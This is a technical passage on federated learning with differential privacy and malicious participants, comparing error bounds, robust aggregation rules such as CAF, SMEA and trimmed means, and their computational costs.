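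The two results differ mainly because they allow honest values of different sizes. Cheu and colleagues fix a range, such as −1 to +1. In the coupled case of the theorem, Allouah and colleagues also allow values up to about 1/(4√η), so the permitted range widens as malicious participants become rarer. Privacy noise has to hide the largest permitted value, and the malicious participants' influence grows with the noise. A range of 1/(4√η) multiplies the squared shift they can cause by 1/(16η), which turns η²/ε² into η/(16ε²). On data with such a wide range, the manipulation attack does produce the theorem's exponent.

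Model training normally clips gradients at a fixed length, the setting Cheu and colleagues studied. There, η/ε² cannot be a lower limit on the squared error, because known protocols do better. With η = 0.001, ε = 1 and a very large number of participants, randomised response has an error of at most about 0.0043, or 0.000019 when squared, while η/ε² is 0.001. For one private average over 100 million phones, with 0.1% of them malicious and ε = 1, the interaction term is about 0.000001 rather than 0.001, in units of the squared clipping length.

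The exponent also affects the claim in Allouah and colleagues' position paper that, for a fixed target error, the tolerable corruption fraction "must decrease quadratically" with the privacy budget. That follows if the error is η/ε², but if it is η²/ε², the tolerable fraction falls only in proportion to ε. Suppose a surveyor using randomised response will accept a shift of 0.1 on the scale from −1 to +1. The survey can then tolerate about 4.6% of respondents lying at ε = 1 and about 0.5% at ε = 0.1, if all the liars report yes. Stricter local privacy still makes the survey about ten times as fragile, but a quadratic fall would have reduced the tolerable fraction to less than 0.05%.

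### When the interaction matters

How much this affects a real model depends on the model's size. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants are malicious, so η = 0.1, and each participant has one record. Every entry in this table must be multiplied by 1/ε².

| Parameters (d) | Privacy alone (d/n) | Interaction in the 2023 theorem (η) | Interaction for clipped gradients (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
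| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

When estimating a single number, the theorem's interaction term is 100 times the error from privacy alone. The two are equal at 100 parameters, and at a million the interaction is negligible. Allouah and colleagues also conclude that the error from local privacy alone dominates once d exceeds f. With the smaller exponent, the two terms are equal at 10 parameters. In either version, a large model trained under local privacy loses far more accuracy to the noise alone than to the interaction between the noise and malicious participants.

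That conclusion depends on the server using a suitable aggregation rule, such as SMEA. For common rules such as the coordinate-wise median, the known guarantees for the interaction term contain an extra factor of d. With 100 malicious participants, the upper limit on the error could then be about 100 times the error from privacy alone, however large the model. The median may do better than this in practice.

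At a million parameters and ε = 1, the table gives an error of 1,000 from privacy alone, while a server that always answers zero has an error of at most 1, so the noise makes the model useless even without an attack. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 100 million participants. If 10% of those were malicious, f would be ten million, well above d, and the error from the interaction would again be at least as large as the error from privacy, at 0.1 by the theorem's formula and 0.01 for clipped gradients. Under user-level local privacy, the error from privacy therefore dominates mostly in systems with too few participants to be useful.

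Under item-level privacy, the noise is manageable when each participant has many records. If each of the 1,000 participants has 100 records, with the same million parameters, ε = 1 and 10% of participants malicious, the privacy term drops to 0.1 and the theorem's interaction term to 0.00001. The robustness term stays at 0.1 · G², because neither more records nor a looser privacy budget reduces it. If the honest gradients differ substantially, attackers do most of their damage by hiding among those differences, and the privacy noise does little more to hide them.

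### Loss on new data

The bounds so far concern the honest participants' data. In July 2026, Boudou and colleagues used uniform stability to derive how the generalisation gap rises and falls. Uniform stability measures how much the loss on any example can change when one honest record is replaced. If that change is always small, the generalisation gap is small too.

Consider gradient descent with T steps of size γ, a convex loss, gradients no longer than C, and privacy noise of standard deviation σ on each parameter. With SMEA as the aggregation rule, and f well below half of n, the change is at most of the order

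γC²T · [1/(nm) + √η + √η · (σ/C) · √(1 + d/n)].

By this bound, privacy noise widens the gap only when some participants are malicious. If η = 0, the noise disappears from the formula, because noise that is independent of the data does not make a model more sensitive to any one record, although it does make the training loss worse. Once some participants are malicious, the last term grows in proportion to the noise and also with the size of the model. The finding that privacy alone dominates for large models therefore applies to the training loss and not to this gap.

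The growth must eventually stop, because differential privacy limits how much one record can matter. If the loss has a maximum, replacing one record changes the expected loss by at most that maximum times (e^ε − 1 + δ), which goes to zero as ε and δ do. Both limits apply to the gap, and the turning point comes when σ is of order C√T/m, up to logarithms. For larger σ, with δ fixed, the attackers' chance of detecting their target record shrinks in proportion to ε.

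Boudou and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that the rise does not come from a weakness in their analysis. The bound is narrower than Cheu and colleagues' result because it applies to one training procedure, which aggregates with SMEA and uses every record at each step. Another aggregation rule might behave differently.

Their experiments varied the noise by a factor of 256, and the initial rise was roughly proportional to the noise, as predicted. With light noise, models with 50 parameters generalised worse than models with 12, but the difference did not follow the predicted square root. With heavy noise the pattern was irregular. A convolutional network trained on colour photographs, which the theory does not cover, showed a similar rise and fall. Results varied so much between runs that the trend appeared only after averaging over many datasets and random seeds. The damage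 grew sharply when three of the seven participants were malicious, in line with a change in the theory's bounds once attackers make up a third of the participants.

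## Is computing cost a third constraint or a property of known algorithms?

The bounds on error hold however long the server computes. Computing time enters the trilemma through the rule the server uses to combine noisy updates. Adding noise and taking a median both take almost no time. In their position paper, Allouah and colleagues argue that privacy noise makes the fast robust rules ineffective, and that the rules that tolerate noise are too slow for large models. The first claim holds up well, but the second depends on how the server does one piece of linear algebra.

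### How privacy noise weakens a trimmed mean

Suppose 100 participants train the network of 431,080 parameters from the earlier examples, and ten of them are malicious. For simplicity, suppose also that the honest gradients are identical except for the privacy noise that each honest participant adds, which has standard deviation s on every parameter. For each parameter, the attackers choose a sign and send an enormous value with that sign.

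Where the attackers push values up, the ten highest are all false, so trimming ten values at each end removes them all. But it also removes the ten lowest, which come from honest participants whose noise happened to be negative, so the 80 honest values that remain average about 0.21s too high.

An error of 0.21s is small for one parameter, but over all 431,080 parameters it adds up to a distance of about 140s (0.21s × √431,080). The noise alone would put the honest average about 69s from the truth. The noise points in a new direction every round, so much of it cancels over time, whereas the attackers can push the same way throughout training.

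Attackers can do nearly as well without sending extreme values. If they shift every parameter by 1.2s, each of their values looks like an ordinary honest one, and the trimmed mean still moves by about 0.15s per parameter, or 100s overall. Allouah and colleagues' 2023 experiments included an attack of this kind, called A Little Is Enough, in which the attackers send the honest average plus a multiple of each parameter's standard deviation.

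A rule that examines whole updates can catch the attackers. Their shared message is about 800s from the honest average, while noise moves a typical honest update only about s in that direction. Honest updates are also far from their average, about 657s, but each in its own direction. No single entry reveals the attackers, but their small, coordinated shifts across all 431,080 entries do.

### The robust-averaging criterion

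Allouah and colleagues turned this idea into a requirement that they call robust averaging. Let x̂ be the server's output. For every group S of n − f updates, with average x̄_S, the output must satisfy

‖x̂ − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · λ_max(S),

where λ_max(S) is the variance of the updates in S along the direction in which they vary most. In matrix terms, it is the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, the d × d table that records how each pair of parameters varies together. The condition covers every group of n − f updates because the server doesn't know which group is the honest one. A smaller κ means a better rule.

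κ cannot be smaller than f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 for ten malicious participants out of 100. To see why, suppose f participants send 1 and everyone else sends 0. If the f malicious participants sent the ones, the honest updates have no variance, so the server must return exactly 0. If they instead sent f of the zeros, the honest average is f/(n − f) and the honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it still returns 0, and its squared error divided by the variance is f/(n − 2f).

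Medians and trimmed means treat each parameter separately, so their guarantees contain the total variance over all d parameters (the trace of the covariance matrix) instead of λ_max, the largest variance in any one direction. The total can be up to d times λ_max, which explains the extra factor of d.

With few participants, the loss factor is smaller than d, because n − f updates can differ from their average in at most n − f − 1 independent directions. In the example, the 90 honest updates have a total variance of 431,080s² and about 4,900s² in their widest direction, so the factor is about 87. This fits the 2025 paper on untrusted participants, where Allouah and colleagues found that replacing their own rule with a trimmed mean made the guaranteed training error n times worse.

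### SMEA: try every group

Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) follows directly from the criterion. The server considers every group of n − f updates, finds each group's largest variance in any direction, and averages the group where this is smallest. Attackers' updates can be in the selected group only if they are close to the honest ones, because a group stretched far in some direction would have a larger maximum variance than the group of only honest updates.

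SMEA's κ is 4f(n − f)/(n − 2f)². In the example, this is 0.56, or 4.5 times the theoretical minimum. SMEA limits the squared error that attackers can cause to about 2,800s², while the trimmed mean's squared error was about 19,600s².

The trouble is the number of groups, since there are about 17 trillion ways to leave out ten of 100 participants. For each group, Allouah and colleagues count on the order of d³ operations to find the widest direction. At a trillion operations per second, one round of training would take 44 billion years.

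They therefore tested SMEA on the 69-parameter phishing task with seven participants, three of them malicious, which gives only 35 groups. Under four kinds of attack, accuracy was around 80% for total privacy budgets of 1.14 and 0.32, and around 75% for 0.19.

They ran the same tests on Filter, an older rule that Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2017 and that needs no search over groups. They made the same observations about Filter as about SMEA, so the exponential computation was already avoidable in 2023, at least in that small test. They objected that Filter requires the server to know in advance roughly how much honest updates vary. They did not know this themselves, so they set the value to zero, which gave the best results.

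### CAF: reduce the weight of suspicious updates

In 2025, Allouah and colleagues changed Filter so that it needs only an upper limit on the number of malicious participants. Their covariance bound-agnostic filter (CAF) has five steps:

1. Give every update a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted average of the updates, the direction in which they vary most around it, and their variance in that direction.
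3. If this variance is the lowest so far, save the average as the best guess.
4. Measure each update's squared distance from the average along that direction, and reduce its weight in proportion, so that the furthest update drops to zero.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the total weight has fallen below n − 2f. In that case, output the best guess.

Suppose ten participants each send one number. Four honest participants send −1, four send 1, and two attackers send 9. The average is 1.8 and the variance is 13.8. The attackers' values are furthest from the average, so their weights drop to 0, while each −1 keeps a weight of 0.85 and each 1 keeps 0.99. CAF saves the new average, 0.08, which has a variance of 0.99. The next pass removes all the −1s and the total weight falls to about 1, so CAF stops and outputs the saved 0.08. The honest average is 0. A trimmed mean would have given 0.33 and the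 median 1.

The furthest update in step 4 has to be one that still has some weight, because the proof relies on each pass removing at least one more update. The published pseudocode instead takes the maximum over all updates, including those with no weight left. The attackers at 9 would then remain the furthest in every pass, and the other weights would hardly fall.

The proof works by contradiction. While the variance in the widest direction is well above the honest variance, the malicious updates must cause most of it, so each pass removes at least as much weight from them as from the honest ones. The malicious updates have only f units of weight in total, so if the variance stayed high in every pass, the total weight removed could never exceed 2f and the algorithm would never stop. But it must stop, because each pass removes an update. The variance was therefore low in at least one pass,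 and the average that CAF saved has a variance at least that low. Attackers who add little variance cannot have moved the average far.

CAF's κ is 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², exactly 1.5 times SMEA's. Replacing SMEA's 17 trillion groups with about 20 passes therefore weakens the guarantee by a factor of 1.5.

The better criterion also matters in practice. Allouah and colleagues compared CAF with five standard rules on images of digits and clothing. Ten honest participants trained alongside up to five malicious ones, with a trusted server and a loose item-level privacy budget of ε = 13.7. When the attackers trained on false labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy, almost the same as training without attackers. The best of the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median only just passed 50%. When the attackers sent reversed gradients, CAF came close to 80%. Another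 rule, Multi-Krum, which averages the updates closest to their neighbours, matched CAF on clothing with false labels but did much worse on digits and against reversed gradients.

### Where the cubic cost comes from

Allouah and colleagues give a running time of order f(nd² + d³) for CAF. The nd² term comes from computing the covariance matrix, and the d³ term from finding its direction of greatest variance. For the network in the example, the matrix alone would take up about 740 gigabytes.

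The server doesn't need to write that matrix down. It can start with a random vector u and compute the inner product of u with each participant's deviation from the average. It then adds up the deviations, each multiplied by its inner product and its weight. The result equals the covariance matrix times u and takes about 2nd operations to compute. Each repetition turns u further towards the widest direction, and about log d repetitions give a good approximation. This procedure, called the power method, reduces the running time to order f · n · d · log d. The researchers used it in their experiments and state that the guarantee still holds up to constants, which they consider easy to show.

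The server can also use an exact shortcut when there are fewer participants than parameters. The widest direction is a linear combination of the participants' deviations, so the server can find it from a table of the inner products of every pair of updates. Computing this n × n table once takes about n²d operations, and each pass then takes about n³.

| Rule | Order of operations per round | n = 100, f = 10, d = 431,080 | At a trillion operations per second |
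|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | nd | 4 × 10⁷ | 0.00004 seconds |
| Trimmed mean | nd log n | 2 × 10⁸ | 0.0002 seconds |
| SMEA | C(n, f) · d³ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 44 billion years |
| CAF, full matrix | f(nd² + d³) | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 9 days |
| CAF, power method | f · n · d · log d | 6 × 10⁹ | 0.006 seconds |
| CAF, inner products | n²d + fn³ | 4 × 10⁹ | 0.004 seconds |

These counts leave out constants, so the times are rough, but constants cannot explain a gap of eight orders of magnitude. With inner products, even SMEA would take about 200 days instead of billions of years, and the remaining time would be due to the number of groups.

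In their position paper, Allouah and colleagues cite only the cubic figure. They write that CAF's "cubic scaling in d remains a bottleneck" and conclude that designers must choose between fast rules that suffer from noise and good rules that take prohibitively long. The CAF paper by the same three researchers, also from 2025, contains the power-method variant that removes this dilemma. For a model with seven billion parameters and the same 100 participants, this variant would take under three minutes per round at a trillion operations per second, and modern accelerators are much faster.

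The system of 100 million phones, 100,000 of them malicious, met the error bound comfortably, but computing time looked like the obstacle. With the power method, CAF would need about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per round, or 16 hours on 1,000 processors of that speed, because of the factor f. Yihe Dong, Samuel Hopkins and Jerry Li had already published a filter in 2019 whose running time is nearly proportional to nd, without the factor f. On this system nd is 4 × 10¹³, which takes less than a minute on one such processor before logarithmic factors. Their method needs an upper limit on the honest variance. The server roughly knows this limit under local DP, because it knows how much noise participants add and how they clip their gradients.

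To compute a plain average, the server can keep a running total and discard each update, but a filter still needs all the updates at once or several passes over them. Storing all the updates from 100 participants takes 2.8 terabytes for a model with seven billion parameters. A filter also needs access to individual updates, so it doesn't work with secure aggregation, which reveals only their sum.

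Participants can reduce storage and uploads by compressing their updates. In *FED-DPROC* (Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and Bitar, 2025), each participant adds privacy noise to its update and then multiplies it by a random matrix, which shortens it from d numbers to a much smaller k. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this projection approximately preserves the distances between updates. The required k grows with the logarithm of the number of updates and does not depend on d. With standard constants, about 4,000 numbers per update are enough to keep the squared distances between 100 updates within 10% of their original values. The server runs the robust rule on the short vectors and expands the result back to d numbers.

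Xia and colleagues report a proof that their method remains robust under this compression, along with better accuracy under attack than existing methods on clothing images and colour photographs. The robust-averaging criterion cannot hold unchanged, though, because it would require the server to recover the update exactly if all honest participants sent the same one, and 4,000 numbers cannot determine 431,080. Compression must add some error, which designers would have to weigh against the savings.

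### Robust rules on encrypted updates

With homomorphic encryption, the server cannot read individual updates, so participants can add less noise and still protect the published model. They must add some noise because encryption hides the updates but not what the finished model reveals. Sharing the noise among n participants lets each add about √n times less than under local DP, which leaves attackers less noise to exploit against a trimmed mean.

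Homomorphic encryption supports additions and multiplications, but a trimmed mean needs comparisons. The server has to build each comparison out of many encrypted operations, and it can't use earlier results to skip comparisons because those results stay encrypted. Comparing every pair among nine participants takes 36 comparisons per parameter, or about 26 million for a model with 713,000 parameters.

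Antoine Choffrut, Guerraoui, Stephan and others built such a system in 2024. As mentioned earlier, it needed over two minutes for a single robust step with nine participants and 713,000 parameters. Allouah and colleagues report that using only a random subset of the participants in each round cut this to 39 seconds with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy on images of digits and on colour photographs matched that of training without privacy protection.

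They also describe the system as 110 times slower than encrypted training without robustness. This ratio compares the two minutes with the time a different system took to average encrypted updates for a larger model, so the slowdown per parameter was more than 110 times. But the two teams wrote different software for different encryption methods, so the ratio doesn't isolate the slowdown caused by robustness. Measuring that would require running a plain average and a trimmed mean in the same system on the same machine.

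Two minutes is also less discouraging than it sounds, because a trimmed mean handles each parameter separately and the work divides easily among machines. At the same speed, a model with seven billion parameters would take two weeks per round on one machine and about 20 minutes on 1,000. That is expensive, but it is an engineering cost that better hardware and encryption can reduce. Adding participants is a bigger problem, because the number of pairs grows with the square of their number. With 100 participants, there are 4,950 pairs per parameter instead of 36.

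### Is there a proof that private and robust learning must be slow?

CAF rules out most such proofs for the task in the trilemma. Its κ is within a constant factor of the best that any rule can achieve, as long as the malicious share stays clearly below half. Allouah and colleagues also show that, under local DP, training with CAF matches SMEA's error guarantee, which is the best known. A theorem could still show that fast algorithms must do slightly worse, but it could not show that they fail.

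Computer scientists have proved gaps of this kind, called information–computation gaps, for related problems. In these problems, a slow algorithm can extract an answer from the data, but no fast algorithm can.

The closest known gap between fast and slow algorithms is in estimating the average of data with Gaussian noise. A server receives such data under local DP when the noise is much larger than the differences between gradients. CAF treats the honest updates as arbitrary, so with a corrupted share η its error is on the order of √η standard deviations. With enough participants, a rule that uses the known shape of the noise can do better. Diakonikolas and colleagues found fast algorithms with an error of about η√ln(1/η), while slow algorithms can reach about η.

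In 2017, Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart proved that algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages cannot close that last gap quickly when the attacker chooses whom to corrupt after seeing the data. This large class includes most known filters. The gap is small, a factor of 1.5 when 10% of participants are malicious and 2.6 when 0.1% are.

Kristian Georgiev and Samuel Hopkins found a wider gap in 2022, in a setting where participants trust the server and only the published result must be private. They started from a link between privacy and robustness. Under DP with δ = 0, changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so changing 100 records multiplies it by at most e^(100ε). If a private algorithm with ε = 1 fails with probability e^(−200), it still fails with probability at most e^(−100) after an attacker has changed 100 records.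 Private algorithms that almost never fail are therefore robust, and any proof that robust estimation is slow also applies to them.

They applied this link to estimating averages in which only k of the d entries are nonzero. Slow algorithms need a number of samples roughly proportional to k, but the known fast ones need about k². Georgiev and Hopkins showed that fast private algorithms with tiny failure probabilities face a similar barrier. This result does not limit standard training, because ordinary gradients have few entries that are exactly zero. It could matter for schemes that force updates to be sparse.

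Mark Bun and Mark Zhandry showed in 2016 that privacy alone can make learning slow. They constructed a classification problem that a fast algorithm can learn, but that no fast algorithm can learn privately. They built it from encrypted messages, and it doesn't resemble any practical task.

Results like these usually depend on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard, and one famous assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has just been refuted. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of three-part conditions, takes exponential time. OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation in October 2026, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Whether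 P equals NP remains open.

| Result | What fast algorithms cannot do | Assumption | Effect of the 2026 refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart | Reach the best error on Gaussian data | None, but it covers only one class of algorithms | None |
| Georgiev and Hopkins | Estimate sparse averages privately from few samples, with almost no failures | A variant of the planted clique conjecture | Does not refute it |
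| Bun and Zhandry | Learn one specially built problem privately | Secure encryption that reveals only the order of the encrypted numbers | Does not refute it |

The planted clique conjecture is about a random graph in which someone has secretly connected a small group of points to one another. According to the conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the group if it is much smaller than √N, where N is the number of points in the graph. A search through small subsets already finds it in about N^(log N) steps, far fewer than exponentially many, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself break the conjecture. The refutation does weaken the usual reason for believing such conjectures, which is that decades of attempts to break them have failed.

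## Does trusting the server remove the conflict?

Trusting the server mostly removes the conflict. The noise added under local DP makes malicious updates harder to detect, whereas a trusted server can inspect the exact updates, discard suspicious ones and add a little noise to the result. Allouah and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that privacy and robustness help each other in this setting. They studied a curious server instead because hospitals and banks may have to protect their data at every stage of training.

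In the earlier example, 1,000 people report incomes capped at 200,000 dollars, and up to 100 of them lie. If a trusted server drops the 100 highest and 100 lowest reports and averages the other 800, changing one report moves the result by at most 250 dollars, compared with 200 for a plain average. For ε = 0.5, the server adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2,400 dollars, compared with 1,900 for the plain average. Under local DP, the noise alone put the plain average off by around 61,000 dollars.

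### A robust estimator is not automatically private

Robustness and differential privacy both limit how much a few records can change a result. In 2009, Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei called robust estimators "an excellent starting point" for private ones. But a single record can still greatly change a robust estimator such as the median. Suppose 101 people each report a number from 0 to 100. If 51 of them report 0 and 50 report 100, the median is 0, and one person switching from 0 to 100 moves it to 100. Noise that hides this switch would have to cover the whole range.

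*Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) traces the gap to two differences. Robustness guarantees assume that honest records come from a well-behaved distribution, but privacy guarantees must hold for every possible dataset. Robust estimators only have to resist outliers, while private ones must also hide changes to ordinary records.

Dwork and Lei solved this with a procedure called propose-test-release. The server proposes a limit on how far one record can move the estimate, then privately tests whether the data are far enough from any dataset that would break the limit. If they are, it releases the estimate with noise scaled to the limit. Otherwise it returns no answer, as it would on the 51–50 split.

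Later researchers extended the idea to many dimensions. In 2021, Xiyang Liu, Weihao Kong, Sham Kakade and Sewoong Oh published a private and robust algorithm that estimates an average in polynomial time. The number of samples it needs for privacy grows as d^1.5, where d is the number of dimensions, whereas the best slow algorithms need a number proportional to d.

### Turning a robust estimator into a private one

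Estimators like these relied on the inner workings of particular robust algorithms. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, gave the first general conversion. It uses only one fact about the robust estimator: how far a given share of false records can move it. Hilal Asi, Jonathan Ullman and Lydia Zakynthinou found the same conversion independently and showed that it gives the best possible error for low-dimensional problems. It has three steps:

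1. Choose a robust estimator and a tolerance, meaning how close two answers must be to count as the same.
2. Give every possible answer a score, which is the smallest number of records that someone would have to change to bring the robust estimate within the tolerance of that answer.
3. Pick an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε · score).

Suppose the 101 people report the numbers 0 to 100, one each. The robust estimator is the median, which is 50, and only exact matches count. To make the median 60, someone would have to change ten of the reports below 60 to 100, so the answer 60 has a score of 10. In general, an answer's score is its distance from 50. With ε = 0.5, the server answers exactly 50 about a quarter of the time and lands within 5 of it about 94% of the time.

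This is private because changing one record changes each score by at most 1. Each answer's weight and the total weight then each change by a factor of at most e^ε, so the privacy budget is at most 2ε, here 1, with δ = 0. The guarantee also covers the 51–50 split, where 0 has a score of 0 and every other answer has a score of 1. The server then returns an almost random number, which hides the person whose record could change the median but makes the answer useless.

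The private answer keeps the median's robustness, because false reports move it about as far as they move the median. If the ten people with the lowest numbers all report 100 instead, the median rises to 60 and the server's answers cluster around 60.

In d dimensions, accuracy depends on a contest between the number of bad answers and the penalty on each. Let α(η) be the largest error of the robust estimator when a fraction η of the n records is false, and let α(η₀) be the tolerance. An answer with a score of ηn must lie within 2α(η) of the truth, because changing ηn records cannot move the robust estimate further than that. The space of such answers can be larger than the space of good ones by a factor of (2α(η)/α(η₀))^d, but each has a weight of only e^(−εηn). Leaving out a small logarithmic term, the penalty wins if

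n ≥ [d · ln(2α(η)/α(η₀)) + ln(1/β)] / (ηε) for every η from η₀ to 1.

The answer is then within 2α(η₀) of the truth, except with a probability of at most 2β.

For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, estimating the average to within α takes on the order of d/α² + d/(αε) samples, plus a term that depends weakly on how large the average might be. The d/α² part is needed even without privacy. With 100 dimensions, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the two parts are 10,000 and 1,000, so privacy adds about 10%. The error formula for local DP gives about a million samples for the same task.

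Scoring is the slow part. It is trivial for a median, but in general the server would have to search through all the ways of changing the records, which takes exponential time. Hopkins and colleagues found a polynomial-time version for robust estimators that use the sum-of-squares method, which replaces the search with a large but solvable optimisation problem. They used it to estimate the average and covariance of Gaussian data privately and robustly, from nearly the smallest possible number of samples. For the covariance of d-dimensional data, earlier polynomial-time methods that were both private and robust needed about d^3.5 samples, and theirs needs about d². For 100 dimensions, that is 10,000 instead of 10 million, ignoring constants.

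Polynomial-time algorithms can still be impractical, because the optimisation problems become very large. The conversion can also waste samples. For a small error in every coordinate, it needs about d/(αε) samples for privacy, but Hopkins and colleagues showed with a finer analysis that fewer are enough when α is small.

### From private to robust

The reverse link, that private algorithms are robust if they almost never fail, underlies the computational gap for sparse averages. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) showed in *Privacy Induces Robustness* that an algorithm with failure probability β tolerates a fraction of roughly ln(1/β)/(εn) false records. With 1,000 records, ε = 1 and a failure rate of 1%, that is four or five records. A δ above zero sets a second limit, about 1% of the records in this example at δ = 0.00001.

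Other randomised algorithms can reach tiny failure rates by running many times, but every run of a private algorithm uses up more of the privacy budget. Georgiev and Hopkins point out that the best private estimators often reach tiny failure rates without repeated runs. Ordinary private training does not guarantee such a low failure rate, so it still needs a robust rule.

Statisticians now use both conversions. For example, *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses the first, in its slow and fast forms, to build private estimators, and the second to prove limits on fast ones. Both conversions concern a server that analyses one batch of similar records, whereas in federated training the participants' data differ and the server publishes a new model every round.

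### The cost of privacy when a quarter of participants are malicious

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, studied federated training with a trusted server. They protect each honest participant's whole dataset against outsiders and against other participants, who see the model after every round. They proved that, in the worst case, the squared length of the gradient at the final model, which would be zero at the optimum, is at least of the order

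(f/n) · G² + (1 + f/n) · d · G² · ln(1/δ) / (ε²(n − f)²).

The first term is the usual one for robustness. The second comes from privacy, and the researchers attribute the factor 1 + f/n to the interaction between robustness and privacy. The number of records per participant doesn't appear because, in the worst case, all of a participant's records are identical.

If a quarter of the participants are malicious, the second term is 1.25/0.75², or about 2.2 times its value without attackers. Most of that increase, a factor of 1.78, arises because only three quarters of the participants are honest, and it would be the same if the malicious quarter had not taken part. Only the remaining factor of 1.25 comes from the interaction.

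Under local DP with clipped gradients, the interaction is a separate term of order η²/ε², which does not shrink as more people join. With a quarter of participants malicious and ε = 1, it is about 0.06 times the squared clipping length. With a trusted server, the entire privacy term, including the factor of 2.2, falls 100-fold each time the number of participants grows tenfold.

The proof divides the participants into three groups. With 1,000 participants, for example, 250 hold data pointing in one direction, 250 hold data pointing in the opposite direction, and 500 hold only zeros. Either of the opposed groups may be malicious, and as in the earlier proofs, the server cannot tell which. The honest averages in the two cases lie on opposite sides of zero. To account for privacy, Xiang and colleagues construct an extra dataset whose average lies between the two honest averages. They argue that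 a server with a small error in both cases would also estimate this average well, and they apply a known limit on private estimation to that estimate.

That last step has a weakness similar to the one in the 2023 theorem. The server never receives the extra dataset, so its answer cannot depend on that data, and the step makes no real use of the algorithm's privacy. This weakness matters little, because f/n is below one half. The interaction is therefore less than half the error from privacy alone, and a bound that ignores constants cannot distinguish a factor of 1.25 from 1. The matching algorithm is more informative because it shows that attackers increase the error from privacy only by a constant factor while they stay clearly below half of the participants.

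### How ByzULDP works

The algorithm, ByzULDP, repeats four steps:

1. Each participant computes a gradient on a small batch of its data, clips it to length C and blends it into a running average of its earlier gradients. This running average, called momentum, smooths out the randomness of small batches, which leaves attackers less variation to hide in.
2. The server blends each participant's message with the previous round's published update, which gets a weight of β.
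3. The server takes the trimmed mean of the blended messages, separately for each parameter.
4. The server adds Gaussian noise to the result, publishes it and moves the model.

The trimmed mean's weakness under local DP doesn't arise here, because the server trims before it adds the noise. The trimmed mean averages n − 2f values for each parameter, so replacing one honest gradient moves the whole update by at most 2C/(n − 2f), however large the model. With 250 malicious participants out of 1,000, this limit is twice that of a plain average, so the noise needs four times the variance. The slightly looser formula in the paper gives five times. For the geometric median, and for Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, the limit is 2C, because one participant may decide the result, as in the 51–50 split. The noise would have to be 500 times as large as for the trimmed mean.

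Xiang and colleagues argue that training also needs the server's blending step. To keep the total privacy budget fixed over T rounds, the noise variance must grow in proportion to T. Without blending, the privacy part of their error bound grows as T/(γL), where γ is the step size and L measures how sharply the loss curves, so longer training makes the bound worse and smaller steps don't help. Blending multiplies one participant's influence on a round by 1 − β, so the server can add less noise. If 1 − β is proportional to the step size, the privacy part becomes proportional to γLT, which smaller steps can reduce.

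A growing upper bound does not prove that training fails, however, and for the trimmed mean, the blending can be described more simply. Adding the same vector to every message moves the trimmed mean by that vector, and scaling every message scales the trimmed mean by the same factor. ByzULDP therefore produces the same updates as a server that adds the full noise to the ordinary trimmed mean and then takes a running average of the noisy results. This averaging is standard momentum, and it does not weaken the privacy guarantee because it only processes outputs that are already private. With β = 0.85, it reduces the standard deviation of the noise in any one step to about 28% of its original value, but each round's noise still reaches the model in full, spread over the following rounds.

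### What the experiments found

Xiang and colleagues simulated 1,000 participants, 250 of them malicious. Each held images from only two of the ten classes. They trained a small image-recognition network, whose layer sizes add up to 26,010 parameters, for 800 rounds on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The table gives the test accuracy of the trimmed mean under four attacks, with no privacy noise added.

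| Attack | Digits, no server momentum | Digits, with it | Clothing, no server momentum | Clothing, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | 80.7% | 83.3% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| Reversed updates | 67.5% | 87.1% | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| Copying one honest participant | 70.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% | 70.8% |
| Rescaled honest average | 73.6% | 89.2% | 60.9% | 74.8% |

Without privacy noise, centred clipping beat the trimmed mean on digits, reaching 88% to 90% accuracy with server momentum. Centred clipping limits how far each update can pull the result from a reference point. Once the server added noise, the trimmed mean was consistently the most accurate, and centred clipping was the only other rule in the ByzULDP framework to reach useful accuracy. This fits the theory, since the noise depends on how far one participant can move each rule's result. The trimmed mean also beat CafCor, a 2025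 algorithm that needs no trusted server. Turning off server momentum lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points in the worst cases.

Accuracy was still lower than in training without attackers, and it fell as privacy became stronger (smaller ε). The trimmed mean needs little computation, on the order of nd log n operations, or about 300 million per round here. Xiang and colleagues contrast this with CafCor's cubic complexity, but the power method removes most of that difference.

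These tests are small, with about 50 or 60 simple images per participant. The theory does not make up for this, because the upper and lower bounds match only for strongly convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl with a single minimum, and even then only up to a factor that depends on how stretched the bowl is. For other losses, including those of neural networks, the privacy error appears under a square root, so an error of 0.0001 could become 0.01.

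The constants are also very large. With a quarter of participants malicious, the guarantee for neural networks only bounds the squared gradient by about 100,000 · G². The squared gradient in this analysis can never exceed C² anyway, so the bound is useful only if G is below about C/300. Participants who hold different classes of images almost certainly differ by more than that.

### Weaker assumptions, and a less trusted server

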